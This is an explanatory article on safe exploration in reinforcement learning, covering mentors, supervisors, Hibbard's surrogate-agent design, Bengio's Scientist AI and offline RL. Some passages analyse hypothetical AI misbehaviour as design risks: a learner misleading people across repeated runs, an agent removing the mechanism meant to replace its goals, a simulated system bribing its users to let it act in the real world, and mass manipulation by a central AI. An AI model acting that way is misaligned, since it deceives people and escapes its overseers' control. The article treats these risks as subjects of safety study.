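# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning by having other agents act in the learner's place

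## What is safe exploration, and why let another agent act?

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and observing what follows. The program has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them do irreversible damage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which revisits a research agenda from 2016, defines safe exploration as limiting the harm and undesirable behaviour that the learning process itself causes. For a self-driving car, this includes harm to people on the road during training, even if the car drives well afterwards. One family of solutions has another agent, human or artificial, act in the learner's place, and the learner learns from what that agent did.

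### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* interacts with an *environment* in steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment (such as the height and speed of a model helicopter), chooses an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a single number measuring how good the result is. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. The *learner* is the agent being trained.

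At the start the learner does not know which actions earn the most reward, so it has to *explore* by trying actions that do not look best on present information but may turn out better. One common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, picks an action at random some fraction of the time. Another, R-max, treats every unfamiliar action as if it gave the maximum reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that neither method has any way to avoid danger. More sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch, could do more harm, since consistently carrying out a bad plan may be worse than taking a few random actions.

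The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a table of transition probabilities p. Its defining property is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the learner got there:

P(sₜ₊₁ = s′ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ) = p(s′ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The learner knows which states and actions exist but has to learn the probabilities and the rewards.

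Because errors made during training count, theorists measure what the learner gives up along the way. *Regret* is the reward that some comparison policy would have collected, minus the reward that the learner did collect:

Regret(T) = E[Σ cₜ] − E[Σ rₜ]

Both sums run from step 1 to step T, and E is the average over chance events. The learner's reward at step t is rₜ, and cₜ is the reward of the comparison policy at step t of its own run from the same starting state. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use the optimal policy for comparison, while Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the policy of a mentor, which may not be optimal. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero, and the algorithm is called "no-regret".

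### Traps, and the assumption that errors can be repaired

A *trap* is a state from which no later choice of actions leads back to good outcomes. For example, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot take off again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give a milder example in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, where skiers avoid going down into a valley that has no lift. Entering a trap is a *catastrophe*, meaning an error that nobody can repair. The term covers a single crashed car as well as larger disasters.

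Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume that the environment has no traps, because an algorithm that starts with no knowledge can rule out an action only by taking it, often many times, and must then be able to get back and try something else. Jaksch and colleagues measure how hard it is to get back by the *diameter* D of an MDP, which is the average number of steps that the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Their algorithm, UCRL2, acts on the most favourable model of the environment that is consistent with its data. With high probability, its regret after T steps grows no faster than D·S·√(A·T), apart from logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Since √T grows more slowly than T, this is a no-regret guarantee. The bound includes D because returning to a good region after one bad action may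 take up to D steps on average. If there is a trap, there is no way back, so D is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret. Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds" on regret.

Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment *ergodic* if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. Informally, this means "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (Jaksch and colleagues call such environments communicating, and keep "ergodic" for the stricter case in which every policy reaches every state.) Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present the condition as a harmless technicality, even though most physical systems would break before the learner had explored a reasonable amount.

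More abstract theory faces the same obstacle. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* examines when a single policy can approach the best attainable average reward in every environment of a class. Such a policy exists for ergodic MDPs but not for some other classes. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) considers what optimality could mean in environments that do not "forgive" wrong actions.

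Researchers have other ways to define traps out of the problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) mentions two. The standard model of online learning assumes that the agent's actions have no lasting effect on the world, and much of reinforcement learning returns the agent to a starting state after each "episode". Less visibly, some definitions of regret compare the learner with a better policy only on the states that the learner itself reaches. As Plaut and colleagues observe in their 2025 paper, a learner that has entered a trap then scores perfectly from that moment on, because no policy could do better inside the trap.

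Developers could also keep the learner in a laboratory or simulator, where errors do little harm, until it has learned enough. This helps, and it is common practice with robots. But Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations in the world that its training did not include, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.

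### Two doors

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In its simplest form, the learner starts in a hall with two doors that look exactly alike. At step 1 it goes through one of them into a room it can never leave. One room gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other gives 0. There are two possible worlds, since the rewarding room may be behind either the left door or the right. In both worlds, the most reward the learner can get over T steps is T − 1.

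Let p be the probability that the learner picks the left door. Whatever its algorithm, the learner observes the same things before choosing in both worlds, so p is the same in both. It loses (1 − p)(T − 1) on average in the world where the left door leads to the reward, and p(T − 1) in the world where the right door does. These losses add up to T − 1, so in at least one world the learner loses (T − 1)/2 or more, which is at least half of what it could have had. With T = 1,001, a learner that tosses a fair coin loses 500 on average in each world. A learner that picks the left door with probability 0.9 loses an average of 100 if the left door leads to the reward and 900 if the right door does.

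A better algorithm cannot solve this problem. The agent gets no reward or information by waiting in the hall, and more computing power doesn't help, because the first informative observation comes only after the irreversible step. A theorem about agents that explore everything shows a similar danger in much richer environments.

The damage comes more from the lack of a way back than from the learner's ignorance. If each room had a door back to the hall, a learner that chose badly would see a reward of 0 at step 2, walk back, and take the other door at step 3. It would lose two steps of reward, however large T was.

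Suppose the rooms still have no exits, but a mentor in the hall knows which door leads to the reward. The learner makes one *query*, which is a request that the mentor act or show what it would do. The mentor indicates that door, and the learner goes through it and collects the full T − 1 in both worlds, without having to enter the bad room to identify it.

The mentor's knowledge removes the loss. If the mentor is right only with probability q, a learner that copies it loses (1 − q)(T − 1) on average, and at q = 1/2 it does no better than tossing a coin. Its regret relative to the mentor is still zero, so low regret relative to a mentor ensures good performance only if the mentor performs well. The essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the general principle while studying learners that can hand a decision to an advisor. If an action leads to a trap in some worlds but is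 necessary for the best result in others, and those worlds can't be told apart beforehand, nobody can guarantee the best result. Somebody has to supply prior knowledge, and the amount they supply limits what a designer can guarantee.

### Four ways to let another agent act

A *proxy* is any agent, human or artificial, that acts in the learner's place. The methods differ in who acts during training and who decides when to switch control.

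| Arrangement | Who acts | Who decides the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies take every action | The proxies only | Nobody, as there is no switch |
| The learner asks a mentor | The learner, except where it asks | The learner |
| A supervisor overrides | The learner, except where the supervisor steps in | The supervisor |
| A proxy acts first and hands over | The proxy, later the learner | Whoever sets the moment of hand-over |

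When proxies take every action, the learner only studies a record of what they did. It cannot fall into a trap itself, but the proxies can, and if they know no more than the learner, the arrangement only shifts the risk to them. In Bill Hibbard's proposal, for example, safe, human-level AIs serve as *surrogate agents* for a learner that never acts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes a related but more modest method, in which the program builds a model from a teacher's demonstrations and works out a policy from it offline.

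A *mentor* is an agent that acts when the learner asks; researchers also use the terms advisor, demonstrator and expert. Acting only on request can save the mentor a great deal of time, since most steps in most tasks are routine. But the learner then has to recognize when it is in an unfamiliar situation and should ask for help.

A *supervisor* watches the learner and overrides its actions on its own initiative, so the learner does not have to recognise when it doesn't know what to do. But the supervisor must see danger in time and keep watching even when nothing is happening. García and Fernández note that the methods in their survey include no rule for when a teacher should step in, and that constant monitoring may be impractical.

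In a *hand-over*, the learner starts from the proxy's experience. García and Fernández describe programs that first train on a teacher's examples and then explore for themselves. This steers the learner towards the useful parts of the environment from the start, but it helps little if the learner later reaches a pair of doors that the proxy never encountered.

These arrangements can blend into one another. García and Fernández cite a method by Rosenstein and Barto that executes a weighted average of two actions, k times the learner's choice plus (1 − k) times the teacher's. A confident learner can set k to 1, and a worried teacher can set it to 0. At values in between, averaging two safe actions can produce an unsafe one. For example, if one action steers left of a tree and the other steers right of it, their average can steer into the tree.

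All four differ from rules that only limit the learner's own actions. Moldovan and Abbeel, for example, require the learner to follow only policies from which it could return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. Under such a rule, the learner still chooses and takes every action itself, and it needs enough prior knowledge to judge before acting whether it will be able to return.

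### Early history

*A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) describes an early use of a human teacher, a supervisor in the terms above. A simple interface let the teacher watch a program learn and supply an action whenever that seemed necessary. The program took the teacher's action as correct for that state, and otherwise followed its own developing policy.

Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996, cited in later papers as 1997), had the learner ask for help. García and Fernández report that Clouse tried two rules for asking. Under the first, the learner asked on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly through training. Under the second, it asked when it was unsure, meaning that its estimates of the long-run value of the available actions were close together. The second rule works in the two-door hall,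 because a learner without experience has no reason to rate one door above the other. It misleads in a maze, where states are so closely connected that the true values of different actions hardly differ, so similar estimates may not reflect a lack of knowledge.

By 2015 there was enough such work for García and Fernández to give "teacher advice" its own branch in their survey. They divided it mainly by whether the learner or the teacher starts the exchange, and noted that the teacher may be a human or a simple controller and need not be an expert. They also observed that researchers had developed some of these methods to spare the learner a long random search rather than to keep it safe, but that the methods turned out to suit risky tasks as well.

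*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then brought the subject to a wider audience in 2016, with a section that describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied problem on its list. The section starts with existing practice, such as programming a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. The override amounts to a very simple supervisor. Such rules work as long as the designers can foresee everything that might go wrong, but they probably cannot do so for a system that runs a power grid. Three of the section's more general approaches draw on another agent's knowledge: expert demonstrations that reduce the need to explore, a trusted policy that permits only those actions from which it could recover, and a human who checks risky actions beforehand. According to the section, the human check may be impractical because the learner may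 need too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge them. The learner would also have to tell risky actions from harmless ones itself, and it would need something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

A human with a working override can still fail to prevent an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* examines two autonomous vehicle accidents and attributes them primarily to people's lack of engagement with the safety feature rather than to how it functioned.

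Theory developed more slowly than these practical proposals. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes Clouse's work as a precursor of its own setting and says that the literature since then offered few theoretical results, nearly all for MDPs.

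## Can a learner that never acts learn through surrogate agents?

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison designed a learner that takes no actions. The learner, part of a larger proposal for AI systems more capable than people, studies the world and reports a model of it. A separate acting agent later uses that model to choose actions.

The division responds to the problem that people are bad at writing down their values. Hibbard wanted powerful AI systems to share those values, so that the systems would have no reason to do things that people hate. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), the book that extends the proposal, describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly gave a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men happily explained why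 they had preferred it.

Translation programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than those that followed linguists' rules, so a program might also learn human values by observing people. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because learning values this way requires a powerful learner, but a powerful AI system is unsafe until it knows human values.

His solution is a powerful learner that only learns and never acts. A useful model has to predict how people and things respond to actions, so the learner's record should include actions, but for safety the learner must not take any itself. For example, a viewer can't find out what the button at a street crossing does from a film in which nobody presses it.

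Hibbard's solution is to have many safe, human-level AI agents act in the learner's place. These surrogate agents are independent of the learner and of each other, and their actions include talking with people and showing them things. The learner observes people, physical objects and the interactions between people and surrogates for a period that the designers set. It records the surrogates' actions in place of its own, and then reports its model.

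### How the learner chooses a model

The record is a history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), where aᵢ is the action at step i and oᵢ is the observation that followed. A candidate model is a program q that takes the actions as input and produces observations, using random numbers where necessary. P(h | q) is the probability that q produces exactly the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. The length of the program in bits is |q|. The learner reports

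λ(h) = argmax P(h | q) · 4^(−|q|)

The argmax picks the program q with the largest product. The factor P(h | q) is larger for programs that fit the record better, and 4^(−|q|) is larger for shorter ones. In Bayes' theorem, 4^(−|q|) is the prior probability of q, which is how strongly the learner believes in q before it has any data. Hibbard uses 4 so that these probabilities add up to no more than 1. There are at most 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so their prior probabilities add up to at most 2ⁿ × 4⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ, and the total over all lengths is at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

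In Hibbard's small example, action a leads to observation 1, a second a leads to 0, and action b leads to 1. Program A ignores the actions and produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it gives this record a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Let program B repeat the sequence 1, 0, 1, which fits the record perfectly. Suppose that A is 5 bits long and B is 7 (real programs would be far longer).

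| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 bits | 7 bits |
| Prior probability | 1/1,024 | 1/16,384 |
| Probability of the record after 3 steps | 0.128 | 1 |
| Product after 3 steps | 0.000125 | 0.000061 |
| Probability of the record after 6 steps | 0.0164 | 1 |
| Product after 6 steps | 0.000016 | 0.000061 |

After three steps the learner reports A, because B's better fit does not make up for its two extra bits. If the next three observations are again 1, 0, 1, the learner switches to B. Each extra bit divides a program's prior probability by four, so the learner chooses a longer program only if the record is more than four times as probable under it for each extra bit.

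With a short record, the designer's choices can decide the result. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) uses the prior 2^(−|q|) for programming languages in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. If A and B kept their lengths, B would win after three steps, with 0.0078 against A's 0.0040, though in practice a new language would also change the lengths. Hibbard accepts in his book that every inference about the world rests on arbitrary assumptions about prior probabilities.

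Hibbard proves that the learner can find λ(h) in a finite number of steps. He allows only programs with limited memory, for which a computer can determine whether they ever finish. One such program stores the observations in a table and reads them out. If it is n bits long, its product is 1 × 4⁻ⁿ. Any longer program has a smaller product even if it fits perfectly, since no probability exceeds 1, so the learner needs to check only programs of up to n bits. But a finite search can still be infeasible. If n were just 100, there would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings to check. Hibbard leaves the search for practical versions to others.

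### The proof that the learner only reports

Hibbard's second proposition is that the learner will report λ(h) accurately and take no "unintended instrumental actions". These are actions that help achieve almost any goal, such as acquiring computing power or removing threats. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi destroys humanity to get more hardware and avoid interference.

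A complete agent in Hibbard's framework has a rule for learning a model, a method for predicting what would follow each action, a utility function that assigns numbers to histories, and a rule for choosing the action with the best expected result. The learner has only the rule for learning a model. One might object that the learner still has an implicit goal, because it maximises P(h | q) · 4^(−|q|), and that reporting the result is a kind of action.

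This description is consistent with the proof, which shows that it does no harm. The product depends only on the record h and the program q. The record is complete before the learner computes or reports anything, so no report can change it. A false report therefore cannot increase the product, and the learner can maximise the product only by finding and reporting the best program. The record might reveal what people plan to do with the model, but the learner makes no predictions, including about the effects of its report.

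Hibbard admits that this may seem obvious but thinks it worth proving because unintended behaviour can be subtle. Here "accurately" means only that the learner faithfully reports the program with the largest product. That program may be wrong about the world, for instance about actions that no surrogate ever took. Whether a learner can infer the effects of its own choices from a record of other agents' choices is a separate, statistical question.

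The proof also concerns an equation, not a physical machine. A real computer would have to stop far short of an exhaustive search, and others could damage or tamper with it. Hibbard discusses both difficulties later in his book, noting that real AI systems are part of their environments and can only approximate their equations.

### What happens if the process repeats

Suppose people read the report and change their behaviour, and the learner then studies a second record that includes the change. This record is also complete before the learner writes the second report, so the proof applies again. As long as each run maximises only its own product, the learner has no incentive to distort one report to benefit the next.

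The proof fails if anything rewards the learner for its results over several runs. Suppose an honest first report scores 5 points and leads to a second record on which the learner can again score 5. A misleading report scores only 3, but it makes people so predictable that the learner scores 9 the second time. A learner that maximises each score separately reports honestly, but one that maximises the total misleads people, because 12 is more than 10. Designers could produce the second kind by accident, for example by trying many versions of the learner and keeping whichever has the best average over time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about AI systems that only answer questions, since a system that maximised its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable.

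Repetition can also mislead a learner that has no motive to deceive. If its model predicts a medicine shortage and people respond by hoarding, the hoarding causes the shortage, and the next record seems to confirm the model.

In Hibbard's design, the acting agent learns a new model periodically, perhaps at every step. From then on, the record contains the actions of an agent that predicts and plans, so the proof about the learner no longer covers the system.

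### One surrogate for each person

The 2012 paper requires surrogates to be independent but says little about how to arrange it. In the book, Hibbard specifies that each surrogate communicates with just one person and that the surrogates do not communicate with each other.

Hibbard's reason comes from a thought experiment about a company named Omniscience, which gives everyone an electronic companion that answers questions, orders food and makes conversation. All the companions connect to one central AI. By combining what it learns from each customer, the AI builds a detailed model of human society, including who influences whom and which ideas will spread. No human could understand this model well enough to build safeguards into it. If the chief executive then tells the AI to maximise profits, it can manipulate people on a huge scale. Hibbard argues that a surrogate that learns about only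 one person, and never shares information with other surrogates, cannot develop a model of society and so cannot pose the same threat.

Under this rule, only the surrogates act, and each knows little about society, though the learner comes to know a great deal about it. The rule limits what a surrogate can do with its knowledge, but it would not stop a fault that all the surrogates share. It also means the record contains no example of a single agent dealing with everybody at once, which the acting agent will have to do.

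Hibbard assumes that safe, human-level surrogates are available and gives no method for building them. An AI that can converse as well as a person must have learned to do so, and if it learned by trial and error, people were exposed to its errors. It also needs some grasp of human values to be safe around people. Building surrogates therefore raises the same chicken-and-egg problem, though in a milder form, because developers can more easily check an agent that is no more capable than they are. A developer who already had such agents would have solved much of the problem of safe AI, but not the part that concerns systems far beyond human ability.

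### The agent that acts on the model

The acting agent does not use the surrogates. To choose between actions, it asks a simulated version of each person, inside the learner's model, to rate how good each possible future is, from 0 to 1. Hibbard prefers this to asking real people to describe their values, because simulated people can judge enormous numbers of particular cases that nobody would think of when writing such a description.

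If the agent asked people in the future to rate their own lives, it could raise the ratings by altering the people. Hibbard avoids this by having the agent simulate people as they are when it starts work. The agent shows these simulated people an interactive picture of the future world, and they rate it. The list of people whose ratings count is also fixed at that time, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please. In the book, Hibbard gives anyone who has died a rating of 0, because leaving out the dead could give the agent a reason to cause the deaths of dissatisfied people.

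The agent then applies a function f to each rating and averages the results. The function rises more slowly as the rating increases. For example, f(x) = log₂(1 + x) meets Hibbard's conditions. Raising one person's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds about 0.12 to the sum of the results, while raising someone else's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.08. The agent therefore has more reason to help people who are badly off.

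Hibbard says he has no proof that this agent avoids all unintended behaviour. He points out that the simulated people look at a future instead of living in it, and that human values do not satisfy the mathematical conditions for a utility function. His main argument for safety is that nearly everyone would rate human extinction close to 0, so the agent would not choose an action that causes it. This works only if the model correctly predicts the action's effects. If the model misses a lethal side effect, the simulated people will give a high rating to a future that won't happen.

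Changes in human values cause a further problem. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to run the world by outdated values, so he has the agent redefine its utility function periodically. But an agent that maximises its present utility function may have an incentive to remove the part of its design that will later replace that function.

Partly to deal with this conflict, a later, three-stage version of Hibbard's design replaces the acting agent with a "self-modeling" agent, which calculates how well its past actions turned out and learns from this to predict the value of new ones. The approach also helps with decisions about acquiring more computing power, since an agent cannot use its limited resources to work out what it would do with greater ones. Hibbard compares the approach to predicting how well an improved chess program will play from the known relation between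 playing strength and search depth.

The self-modeling agent needs experience of what it must predict. After the learner has finished its model, the designers therefore force experiences on the new agent, including self-improvement, random actions, damage, and self-protection. The agent chooses its actions freely only in the final stage. The designers control what it tries in the middle stage, but the consequences are real, so this version brings back some of the exploration that the surrogates were meant to avoid.

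Hibbard suggests delaying the hand-over to this agent until the estimated errors in the learner's model and in the resulting utility function are small enough. He also warns that his proposal, which combines eight parts, is complex and probably contains errors. By 2015, he thought developers might have to rely on statistical confidence instead of logical proof to show that such agents are safe.

### Testing AI designs in simulation

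The learner's model can be useful even if nobody builds the acting agent. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, Hibbard's companion paper from 2012, uses it as a simulator for testing other AI systems. Designers put a proposed system into the simulated world, let it act there until a fixed end time, and then explore what happened using a display that would combine features of Google Earth and Vis5D, a program for viewing weather simulations. They run each test many times because the results depend partly on chance.

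The simulation is meant to show the future that the proposed system would steer towards, according to the model, so that designers can discover whether a harmless-looking utility function leads to something terrible. It does not have to predict the real future accurately. The last part of each run is unreliable, because a system whose utility function doesn't count anything after the end time behaves differently as that time approaches. Hibbard therefore sets the end later than the period the designers care about.

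A catastrophe in a simulator does no real harm as long as the system being tested cannot influence the people outside. The system might learn from the model that it is in a simulation with human users, and could then leave them a message offering to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. To prevent this, Hibbard defines the system's utility function entirely in terms of the simulated world and gives no value to anything after the end time. The users also look at the results only after the run has finished, when accepting a bribe can no longer benefit the system. Hibbard does not claim that these measures fully solve the problem, and he thinks the greatest risk comes from the users, who may be tempted to let the system act in the real world on their behalf.

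### Scientist AI, a later design

Thirteen years after Hibbard's paper, a team under Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal proposed Scientist AI, another powerful system that learns without acting. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to affect the world. Scientist AI is supposed to have intelligence without goals, and it outputs only probabilities. Its world model produces theories that explain the data, and its inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of a given answer to a question.

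Hibbard's learner reports only the single best program, while Scientist AI keeps many theories and weights them by their probability. Suppose programs A and B are the only candidates. After three steps, Hibbard's rule gives A about two-thirds of the total probability and B one-third, so his learner reports A and discards B. If B predicts that an action will do harm and A predicts that it won't, Hibbard's report omits the warning, whereas a system that averages the two gives a one-third probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues want this protection against overconfidence because many different theories often explain the same data equally well.

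Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI would have no hidden motives, and their argument resembles Hibbard's proof. Scientist AI learns from a fixed set of data and changes only its own internal settings, so it cannot improve its score during training by changing the world. They add that it should keep no memory from one question to the next, since an agent needs a lasting record of its goals and situation to pursue those goals. They also expect the preference for short theories to work against hidden agendas, because ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable in advance. They say the threat of hidden agendas needs more research.

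Unlike Hibbard, Bengio and colleagues directly address how a system's answers affect the world. People act on predictions, so a prediction about an election can change its result. Several different predictions might each come true if announced, which would leave the system free to choose among them. One remedy is to ask a hypothetical question, such as what would happen if someone deleted the answer before anyone read it. But the hypothetical situation must not contradict what the system has learned from its data. If the system gives the situation a probability of zero, the conditional probability becomes 0/0, and any answer satisfies the training objective. A second copy of the system can check whether revealing an answer would do harm.

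Scientist AI does not initially need surrogates, because it can learn from existing data, including things people have written. It treats "someone wrote X" as the observation and the truth of X as one possible cause, because people can lie or be mistaken. Bengio and colleagues also describe a later research cycle in which the system proposes experiments that would best distinguish between its theories, people carry them out, and the results are added to the data. The people are then surrogates, but the learner influences what they try. Its outputs therefore affect the data it learns from next, so the fixed record that protects a single round of training may not protect a series of rounds. The team would use another copy of the system to screen out dangerous experiments. They would also have the system treat its own computations as outside the situation it is reasoning about, so that it does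 not propose tampering with the results.

The two designs also differ in how the trained model should be used. Hibbard always intended to connect his model to an agent that acts. Bengio and colleagues treat a similar connection as a way to misuse theirs. Someone could build an agent from Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back the observations. They would rather use the system to help human scientists, and as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. They do not rule out acting agents altogether, and they hope Scientist AI can help determine whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely.

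Scientist AI was a research plan in 2025. Bengio and colleagues proposed approximating the ideal calculations with neural networks, but acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields. More computing power should bring the answers closer to the ideal, but the networks may still miss good theories.

Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system (Booth, 2025, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). In August, LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant towards the work. On 2 July 2026 it released a paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the paper as a formal safety case, with a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions and pursues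 no goals of its own. A safety case for a design is still some way from a working system. Two weeks later, Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, described LawZero as a small organisation whose leaders hoped to create a safe model.

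## What can be learned from actions that someone else chose?

A learner that leaves all the acting to others must learn its policy from a record of what they did. This is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The record is a fixed set of states, actions and rewards, and the learner takes no action until training ends. The rule used to choose the recorded actions is the *behaviour policy*, which may belong to a human driver, an older program, or the surrogate agents in Hibbard's design.

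A learner can imitate the proxies by predicting what they would do in each state and doing the same. Offline reinforcement learning tries to find a better policy than theirs by comparing the results of different actions, which requires estimating what would have happened if a proxy had acted differently. The learner cannot estimate this from the record if no proxy ever took the other action, and its estimate may be wrong if the proxies chose their actions based on something the record leaves out.

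### Actions that the proxies never took

*Coverage* is the extent to which the data include the situations and actions the learned policy will need. Suppose a mentor in the two-door hall goes through the left door a thousand times and always finds the reward. The data then contain strong evidence about the left door but none about the right one, and a million more trips through the left door would not change that.

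This gap would do little harm if the learner recognised it, but the usual algorithms fill it with a guess. They estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. For each recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all actions a′ possible in s′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The record provides r and s′, but it may contain only one or two of the actions possible in s′. A neural network estimates the values of the others by generalising from its training data.

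Some of the learner's guesses about untried actions are too high and others too low, but taking the maximum favours the high ones. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 3 or 7. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is 7 unless all ten are 3, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The learner therefore plans as if it could get 7. It also uses this inflated number to update its estimate for the previous state, then uses that estimate to update the one before it, a process called bootstrapping. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that the standard ways of stabilising Q-learning, including much larger datasets, only slightly reduce this overestimation.

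A learner that acts for itself would soon try an action it overrates, get less than it expected, and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets this correction. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats distributional shift, the mismatch between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, as the central difficulty of the field.

### Pessimism about the unknown

The main remedy is to assume that actions with little data are bad. A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each action's estimated reward and chooses the action with the highest result. In the following example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the margin for an action that proxies tried n times is 1/√n.

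| Action | Times tried | Average reward | Margin | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 400 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

A learner that trusted the averages would choose B because three of its four results were good, but the pessimistic learner chooses C. If the margins hold and A is the best action, A is worth at most 0.80 and C at least 0.61, so choosing C loses at most 0.19. That limit depends on how well the record covers A and is not affected by having so few results for B.

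*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a review of the theory, extends this reasoning from single actions to whole policies. With pessimism, the learner can do nearly as well as any one policy that the data cover well, whereas the guarantees without pessimism require data that cover every policy the learner might consider. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that pessimism is the best possible approach in the worst case for MDPs with a certain linear structure.

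Pessimism, the opposite of the optimism in R-max and UCRL2, is better suited to a world with traps because it keeps the learner close to what the proxies did. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimates for actions outside the data, while other methods penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour policy. However, the learner will never discover a safe shortcut that no proxy took. A reliable margin is also much harder to obtain when the states and actions don't fit in a small table. No two camera images are identical, so a robot cannot count how often a proxy was in its present situation and has to estimate how unfamiliar that situation is.

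### Passive learners in experiments

A passive learner can do badly even with data that were good enough to train another learner. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) based their design on a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

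Ostrovski and colleagues trained two copies of a standard Q-learning program on 57 Atari video games. The active copy played and learned as usual. The passive copy learned from the same batches of data in the same order, and played only when the researchers measured its score. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their networks, yet the passive one generally failed to learn to play adequately. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of the states the active copy visited. In about 12 of the games, the passive copy greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors kept growing.

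Bootstrapping made the problem worse but was not its root cause. When the passive copy learned from the active copy's target values, the overestimation disappeared, but the passive copy still failed in all but the easiest games. The data's coverage mattered more, as the passive copy came closer to the active copy's score when the active copy took more random actions. Extra training on the same data made the passive copy worse.

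In a harsher version, the researchers trained one program, then split it into two identical copies. One stopped learning and kept playing, while the other learned from those games. The learning copy started with a policy that already worked and trained on data from that same policy, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. The data contained few of the actions that a good player avoids, so the network's estimates for those actions could drift until one of them looked best. One of the easy games was Pong, which has only three actions and many states in which no action has irreversible consequences.

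The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive copy's training data came from its own play, and it vanished at 50%. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless something restrains it. Their program had no built-in pessimism, so the results apply to learning without that safeguard.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested DreamerV3, a program that learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what each action leads to, and then practises inside it. Across 31 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, passive copies again did worse than active ones, even though the laws of motion are the same whoever is acting. In a simple maze, only the active copy reached the goal. The typical place on the active copy's final route appeared 650 times in its training data, compared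 with about 55 and 37 times for the two kinds of passive copy, because their policies had led them into places that the data hardly covered. A policy that practises inside a model learns to exploit the model's mistakes, and only the active copy's later experience corrected them.

Chen and colleagues found that expert demonstrations were not enough on their own, and that adding data from deliberate exploration helped. Letting the passive copy act for itself for a number of steps equal to 6% of its dataset also restored full performance. According to *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), Yarats and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms did better than specialised offline ones when the data came from broad exploration.

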